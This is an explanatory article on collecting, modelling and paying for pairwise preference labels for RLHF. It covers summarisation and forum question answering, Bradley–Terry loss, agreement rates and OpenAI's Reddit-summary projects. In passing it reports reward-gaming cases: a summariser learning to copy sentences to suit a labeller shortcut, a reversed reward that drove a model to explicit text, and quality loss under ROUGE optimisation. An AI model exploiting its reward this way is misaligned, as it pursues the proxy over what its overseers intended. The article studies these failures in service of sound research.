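# Pairwise human preference labels for summarisation and community question answering: how they are collected, combined and paid for

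## What is a pairwise preference label, and what is done with it?

A pairwise preference label records which of two texts, written for the same purpose, a person judged better. Researchers collect these labels for tasks that have many acceptable outputs and no automatic score that ranks them reliably. They use the labels to train a preference model, which gives higher scores to texts that people would tend to choose. When developers use these scores to train another model, usually one that generates text, they call the preference model a reward model and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers of large language models now use RLHF widely, but some of its early trials were on two narrower tasks, summarisation and community question answering.

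### The two tasks

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked with posts from the discussion site Reddit, each with a short summary by the poster. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for advice before a date at the beach. One language model's summary mentions that he met the girl a few days ago and includes his questions about what to bring and what to do. Another model's summary leaves out how they met, but mentions that this is his first ever date, that he will cycle there and that he is nervous. Rival summaries of one source, or rival answers to one question, are called candidates. Both candidates here are accurate, and a reader could reasonably want either.

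An automatic score helps little with such a pair. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, counts the words and phrases a candidate shares with a reference text, here the poster's own summary. The candidate about the girl shares three two-word phrases with the reference and the candidate about the bicycle shares four, a difference too small to show which summary is better.

*A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) describes two main kinds of summary. An extractive system copies whole sentences or spans from the source, while an abstractive system writes new text word by word. The survey shows both kinds of summary for a news article about the acrobat Nik Wallenda. The extractive summary is three sentences copied from the article, one of which includes the words "Tough challenge:" from what looks like a photo caption. The abstractive summary reads more smoothly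 and puts several facts in each sentence. Extractive summaries stay faithful to the source but can be repetitive or disjointed. Abstractive summaries, such as the Reddit ones, can contain claims that the source does not support.

Community question answering (cQA) is the task of finding the best answer to a question among those written by members of a public forum. On Stack Exchange, a network of such forums, the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Simpson, Gao and Gurevych (2019), in *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation*, used 2,808 questions from its Apple, Cooking and Travel forums. Each had one accepted answer and a pool of 100 candidates, drawn partly from related questions. One asker wanted to know whether freezing makes whisky go bad. One candidate, which seems to have been written for a different question, discusses how to chill whisky without watering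 it down and whether purists would approve. Another does answer the question, explaining that the freezer should not harm strong spirits, though water can freeze out of weaker drinks.

Most of the difficulty of cQA lies in non-factoid questions. A factoid question asks for a definite fact or entity, such as *who* was the first Prime Minister of India. *Multilingual Non-Factoid Question Answering with Answer Paragraph Selection* (2024) turns this into a non-factoid question by asking *how* Jawaharlal Nehru came to be the first Prime Minister, which takes sentences or paragraphs to answer. The boundary is not sharp. The whiskey question has a fact at its core, yet a useful answer includes an explanation. *MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classes a question as factoid if the key content of its answer is narrowly fixed, however much text surrounds it. It also found that, on 683 open-ended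 Chinese questions of both types, ranking answers by ROUGE had a correlation of only 0.13 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### From candidates to a trained model

Labelling starts with a set of candidates to compare. In cQA, forum members have already written them, but for summarisation researchers have to produce them. Stiennon and colleagues sampled summaries from several language models and added the posters' own summaries. Simpson and colleagues made 10,000 extractive candidates per news topic by drawing sentences at random from the articles.

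Somebody has to choose which pairs to label, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. A pool of 100 answers contains 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 summaries contain almost 50 million. A labeller, who may be a paid worker, a researcher or a user of the system, reads both candidates in a pair and picks one. Some projects also let the labeller declare a tie or state how sure they are.

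When several people judge the same pair, researchers have to combine their labels, for instance by majority vote or with a statistical model of how reliable each labeller is. Many projects collect only one label for most pairs, as Stiennon and colleagues did for their Reddit dataset. In that case, training the preference model combines the labels, because it fits one set of scores to thousands of separate judgements.

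The finished preference model has two main uses. The first is ranking candidates. A forum can use the scores to show the best answer first, and a text generation system can write N summaries and keep the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-N. The second use is training the generator itself, by reinforcement learning, to write texts that score highly. Stiennon and colleagues did this with a penalty that grows as the generator drifts from its original behaviour, because the preference model had scored only a narrow range of summaries and could be badly wrong outside it. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries.

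### Utility and the chance of winning a comparison

To turn choices into scores, a preference model needs an assumption about how people choose. The common one is that each candidate has a utility, a hidden number for how well it meets the judge's needs. The choice is close to random when two candidates have similar utilities, but the one with the higher utility nearly always wins when they are far apart.

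The Bradley–Terry model makes this exact. Write $u_a$ and $u_b$ for the utilities of candidates $a$ and $b$. The probability that a labeller prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u_a}}{e^{u_a}+e^{u_b}} = \sigma(u_a-u_b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry popularised it from 1952, according to the history in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017).

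An older model goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Suppose that a person reading a candidate forms an impression equal to its utility plus some random noise, and picks whichever candidate made the better impression. Candidate $a$ then wins unless the noise happens to outweigh its lead in utility. If the noise follows the Gaussian bell curve, with standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_b$, the probability becomes

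$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_a-u_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the same amount of noise for every candidate this is the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Noise with a different shape, the double-exponential distribution, leads to the Bradley–Terry formula instead, so the two models share one account of choice and differ only in the noise.

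The difference between the two models seldom matters for labelling work. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes their estimates as nearly identical and prefers Bradley–Terry because it is easier to compute. The figures below show how close the two models are. They use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 per candidate so that the two scales match.

| Gap in utility, $u_a-u_b$ | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone–Mosteller |
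|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 72% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% |

They part only at the extremes. At a gap of 4, Bradley–Terry leaves about twice as much room for the worse candidate to win.

Both formulas depend only on the difference between the two utilities. Candidates with utilities 1 and 0 give a 73% preference, and so do candidates with utilities 101 and 100, so no number of labels could distinguish the two cases. Labellers only compare summaries of the same post, so adding a different constant to each post's scores would not change any predicted choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the proof. A summary that scores 3 on one post is therefore not necessarily better than a summary that scores 1 on another. Developers fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the posters' own summaries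 averaged 0.

Differences add up, however, so the model can predict choices that nobody has made. If labellers prefer $a$ to $b$ 73% of the time and $b$ to $c$ 73% of the time, each difference is 1. The difference between $a$ and $c$ is therefore 2, and the model predicts that labellers will prefer $a$ to $c$ 88% of the time.

How much the size of the gap between two reward scores matters depends on how the scores are used. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put candidates in the right order. That is enough for ranking and for best-of-N. It is less clear that it is enough for reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift, because training weighs the score against the penalty, and stretching all the gaps would change the balance between them.

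### How a preference model learns from labels

A preference model is a function that takes a source and a candidate and computes a score $r$, which estimates the candidate's utility. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the candidate's features. Simpson and colleagues used 50 features for each forum answer, which encoded how well it covered different aspects of the question. Stiennon and colleagues instead took a language model that could already write summaries and added a final layer that outputs the score.

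Training adjusts the weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For one label the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

To calculate the loss for one label, the model's score for the rejected candidate is subtracted from its score for the one the labeller chose. The logistic function converts this gap into a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the labeller's choice a high probability, and it grows without limit as the other candidate's score lead increases. A gap of 2 in favour of the labeller's choice gives a loss of 0.13, a gap of 0 gives 0.69, and a gap of 2 in favour of the other candidate gives 2.13. Minimising the average loss over all labels amounts to logistic regression with the difference between two candidates as its input. This is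 also the maximum-likelihood fit of the Bradley–Terry model, meaning that the scores are fitted to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

Each label pushes the score of the chosen candidate up and the score of the rejected one down. The strength of the push equals the probability that the model gave the rejected candidate, so it might be 0.88 for a confident mistake and 0.12 for a choice the model already predicted well. When labels disagree, their pushes can balance. If three out of four people prefer $a$ to $b$, the loss on that pair is smallest at a predicted probability of 75%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1. With only one label, a wider gap always lowers the loss. The scores stay bounded because the same weights must also fit every other pair, often with a penalty on large weights.

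### Agreement rate

The usual check on labels is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two labellers, or a labeller and a model, choose the same candidate. Random guessing gives 50%. Stiennon and colleagues found that two labellers in their training data agreed 72% of the time, excluding pairs on which either had no preference. On a smaller set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The summary with the higher ROUGE score matched people's choice in about 57% of pairs when the summaries came from the models trained by imitation, and in about 50% when they came from the model trained on human feedback.

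Under the Bradley–Terry model, careful labellers should agree about 72% of the time on pairs of middling difficulty, so an agreement rate of 72% is not by itself evidence of sloppy work. Suppose two labellers share the same utilities and judge independently. If the candidates' utilities differ by 1, each labeller picks the better candidate with probability 0.73, so they agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. At a gap of 2 they agree 79% of the time. If every pair had a gap of 1.6, the agreement rate would be 72%.

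The agreement rate depends on the pairs being compared as well as on the people comparing them. The researchers on the Reddit project agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when a model's summary was compared with the poster's. The researchers had defined the task, but they agreed with each other no more often than the labellers agreed with them, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause of disagreement. On comparisons the researchers had discussed, their agreement rose to about 95%, so some of the disagreement must have come from missed details or unsettled criteria, which discussion can resolve.

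People can also disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets of chatbot responses in which several people had judged every pair. After the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% and 44% of cases, while factual or other errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model gave 356 words of considerations and another gave 53 words, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either response. The researchers agreed only moderately on how to sort the disagreements,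 and chatbot requests are looser than an instruction to summarise a post.

Some labels may not reflect any preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no settled opinion. They accept that someone who chooses $a$ over $b$ in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but the same 75% could also come from a habit of picking whichever text appears first. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data they studied, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings were value-laden, and the researchers allow that comparisons between clearly better and worse texts probably rest on stable preferences. High agreement would not show that labels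 measure the right thing, since annotators who all read "helpful" as "informative" will agree with each other while measuring the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving the same person the same item again in a later session, rewording the question, and randomising the order of the candidates.

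## Why ask people to compare two texts instead of scoring one?

The case for asking people to compare two texts rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives. It is strong against automatic scores and reference texts, and less clear against ratings. The alternatives can be cheaper or more informative than comparisons. Software can compute a score such as ROUGE almost for free, researchers can reuse a reference text for years, and a rating from 1 to 5 can convey more information than a choice between two candidates.

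### Automatic scores

Because ROUGE counts only shared wording, a summary gets no credit for "two persons died" when the reference has "2 people passed away". ROUGE can also give high scores to bad summaries. *Estimating Summary Quality with Pairwise Preferences* (Zopf, 2018) describes an experiment in which Jonas Sjöbergh built "summaries" that were only lists of word pairs common in the source documents. No reader would accept them as summaries, yet they scored higher on ROUGE than summaries written by people.

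On the Reddit posts, ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the imitation models and 50% from the human-feedback model. Agreement was low partly because Stiennon and colleagues took both summaries in each pair from the same model, so ROUGE could gain nothing by separating a good model from a bad one. The pairs were hard for people too, with two labellers agreeing on about 71% of those from the larger imitation model and only about 60% of those from the human-feedback model. Even so, ROUGE did no better than always picking the longer summary, which matched the labellers on 57% of pairs from the imitation models and 56% from the human-feedback model.

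ROUGE also makes a poor target for optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues generated up to 2,048 summaries per post and picked the one with the highest score. Human-judged quality peaked at a smaller number of summaries, and at a much lower level, when they scored with ROUGE than when they scored with a reward model.

### Reference texts

Some of the reference texts meant to show what a good output looks like are not very good. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset, a standard collection for news summarisation, uses the bullet-point highlights from the two news sites as its references. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to rate these on a 7-point scale, along with a crude alternative, the first three sentences of the article. The three sentences averaged 6.23 and the references 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer, which explains part of the gap. Correcting for length lowers their average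 to 5.68, still slightly ahead of the references.

The researchers suspected a labelling error and checked 143 of these judgements. In 20 of them, labellers had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point of the article, and ten contained information that was not in the article. This is probably because the sites' editors wrote the highlights for people who had already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. A model that imitated these references perfectly would learn the same omissions and unsupported claims.

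In cQA, the answer that the asker accepted is the obvious reference, though it reflects only one person's opinion. Someone who only wanted to know whether the whisky in the freezer was ruined may accept a one-line reply, while later readers would rather have an explanation of how water freezes out of weaker drinks. Accepting one answer also doesn't rank the others. If researchers count only the accepted answer as correct, a system that puts an equally useful answer first gets no credit.

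Reference summaries also take a long time to write. Zopf cites an estimate that each one took five hours in a 2005 evaluation, and ROUGE needs about four per topic to be reasonably reliable. He instead showed people two sentences from the source documents and asked which contained the more important information. He collected 200 such labels for each of eight news topics, which took under an hour per topic, and let each label count partly towards similar pairs of sentences. He then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to give every source sentence a utility. A summary scored well if its sentences resembled source sentences with high utility.

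This method put two summaries in the same order as human assessors in 67.3% of pairs on one dataset and 68.8% on the other, compared with 65.1% and 67.4% for the best version of ROUGE. The improvement is small, but the method took far less work. The experiment provides little evidence about comparisons of whole summaries, because people only compared sentences. It also cannot show that comparisons are better than ratings, because Zopf used assessors' ratings as the standard.

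### Ratings on a scale

People use rating scales differently. Suppose that person $i$ rates candidate $a$ as

$$\text{rating}_{i,a} = c_i + k_i u_a + \text{noise}$$

where $u_a$ is the candidate's utility, $c_i$ is the person's generosity and $k_i$ is how widely they spread their ratings over the scale. Take a strict rater with $c = 1$ and a lenient one with $c = 3$, set $k = 1$ for both and ignore the noise. The strict rater gives a candidate with utility 2 a rating of 3, and the lenient rater gives a candidate with utility 1 a rating of 4, so the worse candidate comes out ahead. Generosity can also change over time. After a run of poor summaries, a rater may give a mediocre one a higher score than it would have received that morning.

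In a comparison, one person judges both candidates at the same moment, so $c$ applies to both and cancels. Researchers usually correct ratings by standardising them, which means subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by the spread of their scores. This works if all raters see a similar mix of texts. If one rater happens to receive better texts than the others, standardising lowers scores that were deservedly high. Subtracting a single average per rater also doesn't correct for drift in a rater's scoring over time.

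Comparisons do not remove every kind of drift. A labeller might gradually care more about coverage and less about accuracy, which would change which summary wins. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included pairs in most batches that compared an imitation model's summary with the poster's own. The model's share of wins stayed roughly constant over the project.

### Experiments with both formats

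If personal standards were the main source of noise, people should agree more on comparisons than on ratings. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on machine translation, where one source also has many acceptable outputs. They had two systems translate sentences from German TED talks into English and kept 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but different in quality according to an automatic measure. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a 5-point scale. Fourteen compared the pairs and could also answer "no preference". The researchers repeated some items to check whether people agreed with themselves.

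The results below use Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Agreement (α) | 5-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between people, raw | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between people, ratings standardised | 0.28 | – |
| With oneself, on repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between people, without the least consistent people | 0.51 | 0.39 |
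| Between people, without the most contested items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The last two figures for ratings are also standardised. Agreement between people was almost the same in both formats. Standardising the ratings improved agreement, which suggests that differences in personal standards were a problem that researchers could partly correct afterwards. People who compared texts were more consistent with themselves, though with so few participants the difference could be chance (p = 0.16). They also found their task slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 against 4.8 for rating, on a scale where 10 meant very easy.

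Ratings did better than comparisons only when the researchers dropped inconsistent people. That result is fragile because it rests on eight of the sixteen raters and five of the fourteen labellers, with a different cut-off for each group. Dropping contested items helped comparisons more than ratings. A pair can be hard to judge simply because both translations have similar faults, a difficulty that does not arise when a person rates each one alone.

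Kreutzer and colleagues then trained models to predict the feedback, and the model trained on standardised ratings did better than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the comparisons. They judged the models by how well their predictions correlated with an automatic score that counts the edits needed to turn a translation into its reference, so the weaknesses of references also affect this test. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) repeats the figures and criticises researchers for promoting comparisons for summarisation without evaluating their reliability. Stiennon and colleagues reported agreement rates for their comparisons but did not run the same test with ratings.

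Another way to test the formats is to collect ratings and comparisons for the same texts and see whether they match. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) defines a measure called feedback consistency, which converts the ratings of two texts into "first better", "second better" or "equal". The pair scores 1 if a direct comparison gives the same result and 0 if it does not. Someone who rates both texts 4 but clearly prefers one when comparing them is therefore counted as inconsistent, although they may have noticed a difference too small for the rating scale to show.

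Such differences are common. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators judged each pair of chatbot responses. Each annotator first rated both responses on 5-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then compared them. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Overall, though, preferences correlated strongly with the difference in helpfulness ratings (0.90). Annotators compared the responses right after rating them, which probably made the two formats agree more than they would have in separate sessions.

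Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 out of 100, and the one trained on plain comparisons scored 91.5. In early experiments, Bradley–Terry models trained on comparisons derived from ratings were weaker than those trained on comparisons collected directly. The gap on RewardBench is modest and the responses came from chatbots, but together with the translation study it leaves little support for the idea that comparisons are inherently more reliable. The clearest advantage of comparisons is that they need no common scale. This matters most when many people each judge only a few texts, because each person then gives too few scores to standardise well.

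### The effect of the interface

The interface and the exact question can also affect agreement. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) compared two interfaces using six trained annotators who had already judged summaries for at least six months. In the old interface, annotators picked the best of five summaries. In the new one, designed after interviews with the annotators, they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked and could click on a word to highlight it everywhere it appeared. Annotators used each interface on 500 documents, with three annotators per document.

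Agreement on the best summary, measured by Cohen's kappa, fell from 0.59 to 0.46. Like α, kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level. The cause of the drop is unclear because the researchers changed the layout and the task together, and the annotators were new to both. Kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, so lack of practice probably explains part of the drop.

All six annotators said that highlighting was useful, but the logs showed that one had never used it, while another had highlighted 509 words. Gooding and colleagues suspect that annotators felt some pressure to praise a tool their employer had built. The logs also recorded how many times annotators changed their top choice before submitting, which the final choice alone doesn't show. This number was related to how well annotators agreed, so recording such hesitation could help identify difficult comparisons.

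### What a comparison leaves out

A choice between two candidates carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. A 5-point rating can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. These are upper limits, and noise takes up much of the space. If nothing is known beforehand about which candidate is better, and labellers pick the better one with probability $p$, one label provides

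$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which it is. With a utility gap of 1, where $p$ is 0.73, that comes to 0.16 bits. With a gap of 2 it is 0.47 bits.

A single label also doesn't show how much better the preferred text is. A summary gets the same label whether it beats its rival by one well-chosen word or because the rival is about the wrong person. Researchers can estimate the size of the gap by collecting more labels, either on the same pair, where three votes out of four imply a smaller gap than 99 out of 100, or on similar texts, using a model that pools the labels.

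The label also doesn't show whether either candidate was good. If the question was whether freezing ruins whisky and both forum answers discuss how to chill it, the labeller can only choose the better of two unhelpful answers. Training then raises that answer's score relative to the other. A forum that wants to show no answer when every candidate is bad can't set a cutoff from such labels. It can set one from ratings, at least roughly, because a 1 means the answer is bad regardless of the other candidates.

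A preference label also doesn't record why the labeller chose one text over the other. In one pair from the Reddit project, the poster was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covered her worries but wrongly claimed that she doubted whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. The labels alone cannot show that the disagreement was about accuracy and coverage, but separate ratings for each could.

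*Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids* (2019) calls both pairwise comparison and overall rating quite subjective because each asks for a single global judgement. It contrasts them with the Pyramid method, in which annotators break reference summaries into small units of content and check which of them appear in the summary being evaluated. The Pyramid method is more reliable, but it needs reference summaries and a lot of manual work.

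### Grades, ties and a way to reject both

Many projects ask labellers for more than a choice between two texts. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers place each comparison on a 9-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. This brings back some of the trouble with ratings, because two people who are equally sure may pick different points on the scale. The researchers had to find, for each labeller, the confidence level above which they expected that person's choices to match the researchers' own 80% of the time. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training than high-confidence ones, but leaving them out still made the reward model worse.

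Wang and colleagues instead asked how much better the winner was, with three grades from "slightly better" to "much better". They compared two ways of using the grade $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$\text{margin loss} = -\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

$$\text{scaled loss} = -m\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

When the annotator saw a bigger difference, the margin loss requires a wider gap in scores, while the scaled loss counts the label two or three times. For a "much better" label and a score gap of 2, the ordinary loss is 0.13, the scaled loss 0.38 and the margin loss 1.31. On RewardBench, the margin version scored 91.5, no better than plain comparisons, while the scaled version scored 92.7. Starting from the model trained on ratings and then applying the scaled loss gave 93.7, so ratings and comparisons seem to complement each other.

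Developers can train on a tie by setting the target probability to 50%, which pulls the two scores together. But labellers may use a tie option to avoid hard decisions, so Wang and colleagues left it out to make annotators look closely at small differences. Even so, the annotators' choices roughly cancelled out in 22% of samples, which the researchers excluded from training. They could detect these ties only because they had paid for several labels per pair, since a single forced choice between equally good texts looks the same as a real preference.

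A tie does not show whether both texts are good or both are bad, as Kreutzer and colleagues point out. Wang and colleagues dealt with the worst cases by adding the option "neither response is valid". They then removed those judgements from the data, which kept misleading choices out of training but meant the model could not learn from them what an unacceptable response looks like.

### Current practice in research papers

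Researchers still use other formats alongside pairwise comparison. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long generated texts. About 22% used pairwise comparison, 26% yes-or-no judgements, 22% labelled rating scales and 21% numeric scores. Some papers used more than one format. These papers mostly used the judgements to evaluate systems rather than train them, so the shares may differ for preference data.

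The papers often omit information that readers need to judge the labels. Only about half included the guidelines given to annotators, without which a reader cannot tell whether "better" meant more accurate, more complete or more pleasant to read. Only 46% reported any measure of agreement. Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details and counted any mention of them, but the median paper gave only seven.

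Sample sizes are also a weakness. The median was 170 items, and none of the papers had calculated beforehand how many it needed. If 170 independent comparisons split 55% to 45%, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no difference between the two systems.

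## How are summary comparisons collected, and what does each one cost?

OpenAI published two projects that collected comparisons of Reddit summaries, one in 2019 and one in 2020. In the 2019 project, labellers and researchers often disagreed about which summary was best, and the trained model mostly copied sentences from the post. In the 2020 project, some of the same researchers collected comparisons more slowly and supervised the labellers closely. Agreement improved, but the labels took thousands of hours of paid work.

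### Collecting labels while the model trains

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They bought their labels from Scale AI, a labelling company. Each request contained one text and four candidate summaries, and a labeller picked the best, so one reading of the text was enough to compare four summaries.

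The reward model learned from these choices through a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for four candidates. If their scores are $r_0$ to $r_3$, the probability that a labeller picks candidate $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

A candidate that scores one point above each of its rivals has a 73% chance of being picked over one rival, but a 48% chance of being picked over three.

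For their main models, the researchers collected 60,000 labels per dataset while the summariser was training, which they call online collection. They sent the summariser's latest outputs to labellers and retrained the reward model 19 times as the choices came in. Without new labels, the reward model would have had to score summaries unlike any in its training data. Three-quarters of the labels that followed the initial batch were due halfway through training, which paused whenever the labellers fell behind.

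This need for speed made it hard to check the labels. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labellers, using short written instructions and about 100 comparisons the researchers had labelled. When several trusted labellers agreed on a question, Scale turned it into a test question and mixed it in with the real ones to check its freelancers. But the test questions used summaries from the original model, so they looked less and less like the real ones as training went on. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

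Two people choosing at random among four summaries would agree 25% of the time. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary 61% of the time. Researchers and labellers agreed less often, but Ziegler and colleagues report the rate as 46% in their main text and 38% in a more detailed appendix. The appendix gives 46% as the rate between two labellers.

Copying may be one reason for the gap. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Labellers still preferred its summaries to the posters' own on 96% of posts, but they chose the first three sentences of the post over the model's summary 55% of the time. Labellers had instructions to mark down information that was not in the post, but none about copying. Checking that a sentence appears in the post is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is right, and the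 researchers suspect that some labellers relied on this shortcut.

Copying made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate the posters' summaries. The labellers were therefore rewarding something useful, though only part of what the researchers wanted.

Online collection also left labellers no way to alert the researchers to a problem. In a related experiment on continuing stories in a cheerful style, a programming error reversed the reward. Labellers had been told to reject sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They later suggested letting every labeller stop a run.

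### Collecting labels in batches

Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches and retrained their models between batches, which left time to check the work. They first judged many pairs themselves. They then hired a few labellers, discussed the cases on which they disagreed, and wrote instructions for a larger group.

The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: it captures the essence of the post, is clear, is accurate, serves the same purpose as the post, is concise, and has a similar style. The researchers gave no formula for weighing these qualities against each other and expected labellers to learn how to do so through practice and feedback.

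The researchers recruited labellers through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of summary pairs. For some pairs, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labellers stayed on if they worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They were paid by the hour rather than per comparison, so they did not earn more by rushing.

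Labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary alone before they read the post. This exposed problems that are easy to miss after reading the post. In one post, a vet's assistant wrote that a flea treatment called Comfortis was the only thing that had worked on her family's dogs, but that she worried about its side effects. One summary described Comfortis as "not a long term solution". A labeller who has read the post may think this refers to the side effects, but someone who has read only the summary would probably think the treatment had failed.

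The labellers then read the post and recorded their choice on the 9-point confidence scale. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare labellers and show them where they had disagreed with others. The researchers also answered labellers' questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest labellers. They checked regularly for drift in the labellers' standards and found no clear sign of it.

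The table compares agreement in the two projects. The figures in brackets are the same rates rescaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, because guessing is right more often with two candidates than with four. The first column uses the appendix figures.

| Agreement on Reddit summaries | 2019, best of four | 2020, best of two |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |
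| Researcher and labeller | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Two labellers | 46% (0.28) | 72% (0.44) |

Researchers agreed with each other about equally often in both projects, which suggests that the task had not become much easier. How often labellers agreed with researchers changed much more. The comparison is rough because the summaries came from different models. Stiennon and colleagues also changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which mattered. They had trained and selected labellers to agree with them, so the 77% agreement rate partly reflects that selection.

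In the second project, agreement between researchers and labellers ranged from about 65%, when the least skilled labellers compared two summaries by the same trained model, to about 85%, when the most skilled labellers compared an imitation model's summary with the poster's. The average over the whole training set, weighted by how much each labeller contributed, was 73%.

Some evidence suggests that strict selection of labellers is not always worth the cost. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, though all the labellers had already passed the initial training. In a later OpenAI paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group hired from the same suppliers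 without the test agreed 77.3% of the time. The test was partly meant to find people who could recognise harmful text, so agreement is not the only measure of its value.

### Where the compared summaries came from

Stiennon and colleagues published 64,832 comparisons. They had no fixed plan for which summaries to pair, and each batch drew on whatever models they had at the time. They trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far, about 11,000 for the first and about 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 for the next three. The pairs from their listed sources fall into three broad kinds.

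| Summaries in the pair | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One by a model, one by the poster | about 28,200 | 44% |
| Both by the same model | about 26,800 | 41% |
| By two different models | about 9,600 | 15% |

"Model" here includes best-of-N systems, which the researchers explored as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning that needs no further training of the summariser.

More than half of the labels compare summaries that came only from the original posters or the first two imitation models. In about 13% of the pairs, both summaries came from models trained by reinforcement learning. These summaries are the most similar to those that the final reward model had to score, and the pairs were among the hardest for people to judge. Labels on easier pairs were more likely to match the researchers' choices, but they gave the researchers less information about the summaries they were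 trying to improve.

### The cost of one comparison

A labeller has to read the source, read both candidates and decide between them. If $w$ is the wage and each $t$ is a length of time, one comparison costs

$$\text{cost} = w\,(t_{\text{source}} + 2\,t_{\text{candidate}} + t_{\text{decide}}) + \text{training and checking}$$

If a labeller earns $20 an hour and spends 60 seconds reading the post, 15 seconds reading each of the two summaries and 30 seconds deciding, one comparison takes two minutes and costs about $0.67. Half of that pays for reading the post, which takes the same time whichever summaries the labeller compares.

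Training and checking can add a lot to this figure. The amounts below use the same invented wage.

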